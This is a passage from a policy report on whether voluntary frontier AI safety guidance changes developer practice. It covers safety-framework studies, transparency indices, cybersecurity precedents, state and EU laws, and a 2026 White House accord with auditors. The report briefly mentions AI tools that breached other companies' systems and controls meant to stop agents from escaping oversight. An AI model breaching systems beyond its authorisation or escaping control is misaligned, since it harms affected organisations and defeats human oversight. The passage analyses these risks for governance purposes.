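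METR records only whether an element is present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

METR found some form of accountability in every framework, while Stelling and colleagues gave seven companies zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. These findings are compatible because a company that plans some board oversight has accountability in METR's sense, even though an aviation regulator would expect far more.

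Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage, and it could be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. Their most useful figure instead compares companies with their peers. A company that adopted the best existing practice in the AI industry on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and at least one AI company has already committed to each of those practices. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which NIST also leaves to companies to decide.

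### How the frameworks have changed

Companies keep revising these documents, so any score soon applies to an old version. Zhu traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. About 300 existing commitments changed in substance, and in 75% of these cases the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With them included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Developers have been adding commitments to their frameworks while weakening existing ones.

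Some of the losses are important. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but the company deleted that figure. OpenAI's first framework included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not include the change in its list of revisions. Institutes depend on voluntary access, so they would want to keep such a commitment in writing.

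Other companies also left changes out when describing their revisions, as OpenAI did. Zhu checked whether readers could learn what had changed from each company's own account of a revision. Companies failed to identify 64% of the substantive changes, either giving no hint of them (30% of the total) or indicating only that something in that general area had changed. They failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, but it did not do so for its largest revision, in which it weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the 60 existing commitments it changed.

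Language models did much of the coding for this study, and Zhu was the only human coder. Other models recoded a sample and got similar totals, but their ratings of how clearly a company had announced a change often differed. The direction of the findings is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### The two indices

Two indices cover more than safety frameworks, and both have had several editions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data and energy use to effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

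Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method, as the organisers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items, which still shows that outsiders can get information by asking for it.

The fall is harder to interpret. For 2025 the organisers added new items, included companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made the criteria for several items stricter. The newcomers don't fully explain the fall, because Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. The harder items might explain those two falls, but some disclosure also declined. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Scoring the companies' 2024 reports on the 2025 items could settle the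 question.

The other index is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their testing, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four got a lower grade, three got the same grade, and only Meta improved.

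Over a longer period, the leaders have done better. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic got a C, the other five companies got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Part of the improvement may come from better information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the index's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition.

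The July panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. Seven months earlier, METR had counted all four among the companies with halting conditions, so its table is now out of date on arguably the most important point. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

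The same company can do very well in one study and badly in another:

| Company | White House items, end of 2024 | Safety framework, December 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Middle group (average 36) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Middle group | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Middle group | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | No | 95 | Not graded |
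| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | 14 | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | Bottom group (average 15) | F |

IBM has the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index but no framework for severe risks. A company can be very open about its training data without having a plan for a model that helps people make weapons. xAI has a written plan of this kind, but the company discloses little and the experts thought poorly of its practices. The Transparency Index is therefore a good starting point for finding out what went into a model, but weak evidence of whether developers are preparing for catastrophic misuse.

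The trends differ by measure. The number of frameworks rose until early 2025 and then levelled off, while existing ones became less strict. Companies disclosed more when the organisers asked for reports. Expert grades improved between 2024 and 2025, then fell for half the companies. This is consistent with companies responding to government attention in 2023 and 2024 and relaxing when it moved elsewhere, but the studies don't establish that, particularly because the indices' rules also changed over time.

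### Do companies follow the institutes' own documents?

Very few studies score developers against government guidance. Wang and colleagues mention two from 2023, one assessing companies against NIST's Risk Management Framework and the other against the British government's recommendations. Both predate the US institute's first guideline. Nobody seems to have published an item-by-item score of frontier developers against the misuse guideline (800-1) or the benchmark draft (800-2).

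Such a study would be easy to justify, because the Seoul signatories promised to "take into account emerging best practice, international standards, and science", according to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). An institute's guidelines are an obvious candidate for best practice.

Zhu found one passage in Anthropic's compliance framework that follows a law, California's AI transparency act, almost word for word. The passage covers how the company must explain updates. A researcher could likewise search versions of the frameworks published after July 2024 for phrases found only in 800-1.

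A framework can cover the same subject as the guidance without having been influenced by it. Eleven of the 12 frameworks deal with the theft of model weights, as does NIST's 800-1, but the White House commitments covered it a year before 800-1's first draft, and Anthropic's policy covered it ten months before.

### How to separate influence from coincidence

All these studies depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. A company can promise a chemical test and not run it, or run one and never mention it. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the index scored considerably higher, so scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into the scoring process. Even when a company changes its practices after a guideline is published, the guideline may not be the cause.

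Zhu compared revisions to companies' frameworks before and after California's law took effect. The law requires companies to publish a justification when they change their frameworks. Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in three revisions before the law and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. The comparison also had no group of similar companies outside the law's reach, so it can't show what would have happened without the law.

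A better design adds a comparison group. Because 800-1 reached every developer at once, the study has to compare practices instead of companies. A researcher could list 20 practices that 800-1 recommends against misuse, such as writing profiles of likely attackers, and 20 similar practices against accidents that it omits, such as writing scenarios in which a model escapes control. The researcher would then check each company's documents for all 40 practices, before July 2024 and about a year later.

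Suppose, in an invented example, that companies had 40% of the covered practices before the draft and 60% afterwards, while the other practices went from 35% to 50%. The estimated effect of the guideline is

(60 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 5 percentage points.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised both groups' scores, such as public pressure or larger safety teams. A study without the comparison would have attributed all 20 points to NIST.

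This comparison works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the guideline. But NIST took some of its practices from leading companies, so it may have picked ones that were already spreading. The researcher should run the same comparison for the year before the draft. If the covered practices were already growing five points a year faster than the others, the guideline probably had no effect.

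With so few companies, the estimate would also be imprecise. If the five-point figure were the average of 12 companies with a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 13, so only a large effect would be distinguishable from zero.

When NIST dropped its instruction to set risk thresholds in January 2025, it also accidentally created a way to test whether companies follow its guideline. If they follow it closely, their thresholds should have weakened after that date by more than their other commitments did. Zhu found that revisions often removed the numbers from thresholds, but competition could have had the same effect, and nobody has compared the timing. The 43 framework versions that Zhu collected and released would be a good starting point for that comparison.

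Comparing companies makes more sense for the Seoul commitments, because some developers signed and others did not. DeepSeek, which did not sign, got an F for its safety framework in the July index. But companies chose whether to sign, and those that already planned to write a framework gave up the least by promising one. Non-signatories also differ from signatories in their home countries and in how they release their models. A fair comparison would match each signatory with a similar non-signatory that had no framework before May 2024, and there may not be enough such companies.

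Even if done well, the comparison would cover only what companies write. Checking what they do requires access to internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information to check developers' practices and safety claims. These auditors could look up when a company first planned a chemical test, whether it ran the test on the next model, and whether the staff who planned it had a copy of NIST's draft.

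## Surveys, trials with practitioners and the record of cybersecurity guidance

An employee having a copy of NIST's draft doesn't show that it changed a decision. Researchers have asked organisations which guidance influences them and have run experiments on people who write software, but very little of this work concerns frontier developers. NIST also has a much older voluntary framework for cybersecurity, and US agencies have spent years trying to measure its effects.

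### What organisations say they use

The most direct recent measure of the influence of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework comes from a 2025 survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly review of the field. The survey polled business leaders in many regions and industries, but none in China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 33% cited the Framework as an influence on their responsible AI practices, while 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001, a formal standard for managing AI, and 60% cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

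A third is a respectable share for a voluntary document, but it doesn't measure how much companies used the Framework. A company could cite it as an influence after borrowing one definition or after working through all 72 of its statements. The Framework was also a new entry in the 2025 results, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

Other answers suggest that businesses adopted responsible AI policies faster than their results improved. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of businesses with no such policy fell from 24% to 11%. The share reporting AI incidents stayed at 8%, and among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The share rating their own incident response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. The policies may still have helped, since businesses may have been using more AI or noticing more of its failures.

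A survey that asked a broader question found a higher figure. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) covers a survey by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which more than 670 people in 45 countries answered in spring 2024. Asked whether their organisation was currently working on AI governance, 77% said yes, including 30% of those whose organisations did not use AI. People who work on governance are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, which would also raise the figure. 61% named a lack of tangible metrics as a difficulty in reporting on AI governance, so many of them could not easily have shown that their work was effective.

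Most respondents to such surveys work for organisations that buy AI or build products on another company's model. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), for example, polled auditors and security and privacy staff, 90% of whom believed that employees in their organisation were using AI. Frontier developers would be a very small share of respondents even if they all took part. The 12 companies with published safety frameworks would have made up less than 2% of IAPP's sample.

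### Experiments with software developers

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on whether reading a code of ethics changes people's decisions, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to see the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and told them that it was the backbone of the company's culture. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, involving issues such as collecting users' data and reporting a problem.

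The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not were willing to write such software.

The widest gap among professionals was in an intellectual property case, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of the others picked the same option. That gap would have counted as significant on its own, but with 11 independent questions, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 43% of the time, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

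The study would probably have missed an effect as small as one changed decision in ten. By a rough calculation, with groups of 49 and 56 people, the difference would have to be about 27 percentage points or more for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Several earlier studies of business codes found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no effect.

McNamara and colleagues also asked students about news stories. None of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The study did not randomise who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so knowing it may not be the cause. If it is, an institute might change more decisions with a detailed incident report than with a list of principles.

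A code of ethics is also much vaguer than NIST's misuse guideline, which names specific tests and records. A frontier developer's release decisions involve managers, lawyers and a lot of money, whereas these participants answered a questionnaire alone.

Training may work better than a document. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number you see, even an irrelevant one. They showed developers a high or low productivity figure before asking them to estimate their own projects' productivity. A workshop on such biases reduced the effect, mainly for the high figure, but did not remove it. Staff who forecast a new model's risk from an older model's scores could make the same mistake, and an institute could run workshops for them.

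The closest trial with AI practitioners is *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), in which about 400 AI engineers wrote programs to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of AI ethics and technical knowledge of it, then checked 8.2 million predictions for bias. About a third of the benefit of better training data arose because it led engineers to work harder and respond more to incentives. Guidance might likewise achieve more if it came with good test questions or software. Engineers who scored low on a psychological test of implicit bias did not write less biased programs, which is a reason to examine people's work as well as their attitudes.

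Nobody seems to have run a trial like this with an institute's guideline, although it would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask 100 safety engineers to write a test plan for the same hypothetical model and give half of them the misuse guideline. Experts who did not know which engineers had the guideline could then check each plan for a profile of likely attackers, a comparison group, and a result that would delay the release.

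### Twelve years of the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published its Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity in February 2014, a year after a presidential order called for it. Like the later AI framework, it is voluntary and leaves users to set their own targets. It originally grouped security work under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 2.0 added a sixth, govern, in February 2024, after most of the measurements described below were taken.

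The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly asked what the framework achieved. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that the framework had been downloaded about 1.6 million times by October 2021. But the agencies responsible for the country's 16 critical sectors, such as energy and banking, had determined how widely organisations used it in only three sectors. They had begun to do so in four and had taken no steps in the other nine.

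GAO did not accept downloads of a related toolkit as proof of adoption, for much the same reason that downloads of Inspect are poor evidence. Agencies collected other figures, including one for hospitals from GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), which GAO has kept updating, but these measure quite different things.

| Sector | What the agency measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | Contracts with a clause requiring a related set of NIST security measures | About 95% |
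| Federal government | Agencies at risk or high risk, partly because they had not adopted parts of the framework | 71 of 96 |
| Water | Eligible utilities that had adopted the framework | 146 of 264 |
| Information technology | Small and medium-sized firms using it, among those that answered a survey | 63 of 100 |
| Energy | Respondents to a poll of security experts who reported implementing it | 71% |
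| Hospitals | Average share of the framework adopted, among hospitals that answered a survey | 70.7% |

The highest figure comes from a sector where the government made the measures compulsory, and it is a count of contract clauses rather than of working defences. The survey of technology firms used 100 responses to represent eight sectors, each with thousands of businesses.

Evidence of improvement is weaker. The 146 water utilities went from carrying out 38% of the framework's activities to 50% after two follow-up assessments. But they had volunteered for individual assessments and action plans, and there was no comparison group, so the effect of the document itself is unknown. The Department of Homeland Security used a more direct measure of security and found that known, exploited flaws declined on the networks of organisations enrolled in its scanning service. The scanning itself could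 explain this decline, even if the framework had no effect, because it shows organisations where their flaws are.

None of these figures links the framework to fewer successful attacks. All 12 organisations that GAO interviewed for the 2020 report used the framework and described benefits, such as identifying risks, so it may well have helped. The agencies mostly couldn't find out whether it had. The Department of Agriculture sent questions to food and farming organisations and concluded in January 2025 that the improvement was "unknown", partly because the organisations were unwilling to share information. GAO marked its recommendation to the department as implemented. The Treasury told GAO that it could not compel banks to answer, and that banks were unlikely to adopt the framework unless their regulators required it.

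### Cyber Essentials and its insurance figures

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, also launched in 2014, is narrower and easier to check. A firm that puts five kinds of basic protection in place, including firewalls and prompt security updates, receives a certificate valid for one year. At the basic level, a certification body reviews the firm's self-assessment, and the higher level adds independent testing.

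The British government favours insurance data as evidence for the scheme. The National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) *Annual Review 2022* reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to claim on cyber insurance. A year later, the figure was 80% fewer claims compared with uncertified organisations on the same policy. By 2024 it was 92%, which the NCSC says is based on data from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. In a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, published by the UK government, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that the government could "now prove" the scheme's value.

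The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British technology department (DSIT) and published the same day, was more careful. It surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. The certificate holders thought they would very likely have adopted the protections anyway, and the evaluators noted that such organisations may already have been more inclined towards security.

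That inclination could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose certificates have no effect on claims, and careful firms make one claim a year per 100 firms while careless firms make six. If only careful firms get certificates, and a fifth of uncertified firms are careful, uncertified firms average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5 claims per 100 firms. Certified firms would then make 80% fewer claims than uncertified firms.

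The real effect is probably not zero. An earlier technical study cited in the evaluation found that the protections mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were mitigated without the protections. Firms may also overestimate what they would have done unprompted. Of 53 organisations that held a well-known international security certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the scheme's requirements.

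Firms that got certified because a customer insisted could provide a better estimate. Government contract requirements were the most common main reason for first getting a certificate, given by 35% of users. These firms did not sign up out of special concern for security, so a change in their claims after certification, compared with similar firms without such contracts, would be more convincing than the 92% figure. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that even with this pressure, fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate after ten years.

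### Who would reward a frontier developer

Customers, auditors, insurers and visible breaches gave organisations reasons to follow cybersecurity guidance. Frontier AI developers face some of the same pressures, but these are least effective for the severe risks that the institutes were set up to address.

Customers influence organisations' security and governance practices. A third of the contracts that Cyber Essentials users signed in the year before the survey required the certificate. In IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025), reputation (87%) and consumer expectations (79%) most often motivated organisations' work on digital governance, ahead of technological risk (62%). A bank that buys a frontier model can demand evidence that the model won't leak account details. But the bank loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to plan a poisoning, so it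 has less reason to ask about that risk.

Insurers have a similar problem pricing the risk that someone makes a weapon with a chatbot's help. A cyber insurer covers thousands of fairly similar firms and sees within a year which of them make claims. Weapons made with a chatbot's help have no such record, there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare, and most victims would have no contract with the developer. An insurer could more easily price ordinary failures, such as a customer service bot that promises refunds it shouldn't.

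Cyber Essentials also has more than 340 certification bodies with over 900 assessors. Frontier AI has the government institutes and a few outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and they mostly depend on the developer's permission to access unreleased models. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe to release.

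Everyday AI failures are quite visible. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists 362 reported incidents for 2025. That July, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler, and public embarrassment was enough to make the company remove the content and temporarily suspend the chatbot's text replies. AI help with building a weapon is much harder to see, because the user has strong reasons to hide it and investigators may never learn which model was involved. AI-assisted hacking falls in between, because the victim of a ransomware attack knows about the attack but usually not about the model.

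Uptake of AI guidance should be easier to measure than uptake of cybersecurity guidance was. American agencies had to survey thousands of firms, while an institute could ask every frontier developer the same ten questions each year, including whether staff had used a given guideline, which tests they added because of it, and which recommendations they rejected. Developers could refuse to answer, as many food companies did, but there are so few of them that an institute could publish the names of those that refused.

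## Laws and agreements that give voluntary guidance force

An institute can ask developers whether they followed a guideline but can't make them follow it, while legislatures, regulators and large customers have more power. A voluntary text can become binding in five main ways: a law refers to it, a law gives companies a legal defence if they follow the text, a regulator accepts it as evidence of compliance, a purchaser writes it into contracts, or a standards body adopts it. All five have happened to some government guidance, though rarely to the institutes' advice on frontier models.

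### A defence in Texas, and one that Colorado dropped

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans building or using AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the company first gets 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties go up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

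The Texas defence gives frontier developers only a weak reason to adopt the Profile. The act punishes intent, so a company that honestly misjudged how much its model could help a poisoner would probably not need the defence. NIST can also change the terms of the defence without a vote in Texas by revising the Profile, because the act refers to the "most recent version".

Colorado's 2024 AI act relied on NIST much more heavily. Organisations that used AI to make decisions about jobs, loans or housing would have needed a risk management programme, which the state would have judged partly against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. An organisation that followed the Framework and had found and fixed a violation itself would have had a defence against a penalty of up to $20,000. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect. The new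 law, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027. It drops the mandatory risk programme and the Framework defence, and relies instead on notices, explanations and human review of automated decisions. Companies that had started adopting the Framework because of the 2024 act lost that legal reason to continue.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI act, SB 53, applies more directly to the companies institutes focus on. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

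A company can meet this requirement by writing that it reviews NIST's publications and uses what it finds helpful. But the act also requires the company to follow its own framework and bans materially false statements about its compliance. If a developer wrote that it prepares attacker profiles, as the misuse guideline recommends, the state could penalise it for not preparing them. Specific promises are therefore more useful to outsiders but riskier for the company, which gives it a reason to write vaguer ones.

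SB 53 could also make some federal guidance binding. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but California's emergency services office may designate a federal guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards as an alternative. A developer that chose to follow the document would violate California law if it failed to meet the document's standards. A later version of the October 2026 incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA might qualify if it set firm deadlines.

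New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors check each company only against its own published framework, companies with vaguer frameworks will have easier audits.

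These fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, and would probably worry more about the publicity from a state lawsuit.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, that would be $600 million.

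The act describes the duties only in broad terms. The voluntary EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Until a formal European standard exists, a company may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which may reduce the penalty.

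The Code's safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. They must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and hold a model back if the risk is higher. They must also send the EU AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, have independent outsiders evaluate it. NIST dropped similar thresholds from its misuse guideline, so an American company that signs the Code commits to a practice that its own government no longer recommends.

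OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, too short to judge how strictly it will interpret the Code.

### Purchasers and standards bodies

The US Department of Defense makes some NIST guidance compulsory through its contracts. A standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that hold sensitive defence information to protect it with the measures in NIST SP 800-171. NIST cannot order an arms manufacturer to comply, but a manufacturer that refuses loses its contract. No similar clause seems to exist for the misuse guideline.

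A country's guidance can also influence foreign law, though more slowly, if a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopts it as an international standard. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2025, NIST started a pilot in which it writes "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can use as a starting point. The practice document that ten governments based on NIST's benchmark draft could be another starting point, since it already has support outside the United States.

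ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If a new generation of AI models came out every five months, about seven generations would appear in that time. ISO standards therefore suit definitions and record-keeping much better than lists of tests.

### What Washington did in 2026

The federal government took a different course from the states in June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. The director of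 the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside can catch errors, and proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and take no money from developers. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this licensing in practice. The government changed what both developers released without having published a safety standard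 that either could have met beforehand.

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen reported. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. Companies that have seen the framework may be able to follow it, but legislators, customers and outside auditors cannot use it as a standard.

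On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
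- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that repairs happen

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices themselves, which is one of the jobs the White House gave its new institute in 2023.

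The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be policing each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers and might treat a broken safety promise as deception.

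The text leaves room for later legislation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" and reports that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had committed to it before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents.

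A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October with a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six companies, which accepted the first deadlines, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

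### What would the auditors check?

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that someone else wrote. The accord has no equivalent rules yet. On the December timetable, each company hires its auditor a month before it must have its own minimum standards. An auditor who starts in January could help write those standards, which would make it harder to judge them impartially.

Even the auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December statement, in which the companies agree to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An assessor might visit once a year to examine records, whereas a monitor would need continuous access to models and staff.

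Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or leave the largest risks out of the audit's scope, and still get a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does leave this gap, and customers would have trouble seeing it.

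Several existing or planned texts could fill this gap, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a developer has adequate controls to stop its models from helping with chemical weapons.

| Possible standard | Who writes it | What the auditor could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum internal standards | Each company | Whether the company did what it had written down | The company chooses how much to demand of itself |
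| Shared industry standards | The six signatories, or a body they set up | The same list of controls at every company | The companies under audit write the test |
| Misuse guideline (AI 800-1) | NIST | Attacker profiles, test results, red-team records | Unfinished, with no limit on acceptable risk |
| Incident practices of October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Agents' access, shutdown procedures, reports to the government | Written for agents that escape control, not for poisoners |
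| Safety chapter of the EU Code | The EU's appointed experts | Whether the model stayed within limits set in advance | The company still proposes the limits |
| Classified benchmark | NSA | Very little without a security clearance | Secret, and only about hacking |

The difference matters most when a test finds a serious risk. Suppose a study finds a large uplift for novices and the company releases the model anyway. Under its own minimum standards, the company might pass the audit because it had promised only to run the study. Under the misuse guideline, the auditor could ask for the company's written reasons but would have no limit to compare them with. Under the EU Code, the auditor could check whether the result exceeded the level of risk the company had said it would accept.

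AI companies are the most likely to write the standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), by a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues that self-regulation can be effective but needs the government and other interested groups to take part. Companies know their own systems best and can revise a rule quickly, but they also share an interest in rules they will all pass.

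Auditors would be more independent if developers did not choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks, collect fees from developers, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would then not have to please a developer to get next year's work. But developers could choose whether to join, and a company that expected a bad report would have the most reason to stay out. Illinois could partly solve this problem, because its audits are compulsory. Those audits begin in about a year, so anyone who wants to write the standard for them has until then.

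NIST could do much of this work without new powers. It could finish the misuse guideline, mark the practices that an auditor can verify from records, and restore the advice to set thresholds before testing. A company would still choose its own threshold, but an auditor could see whether the company had changed it after a bad result.

### Does legal force help?

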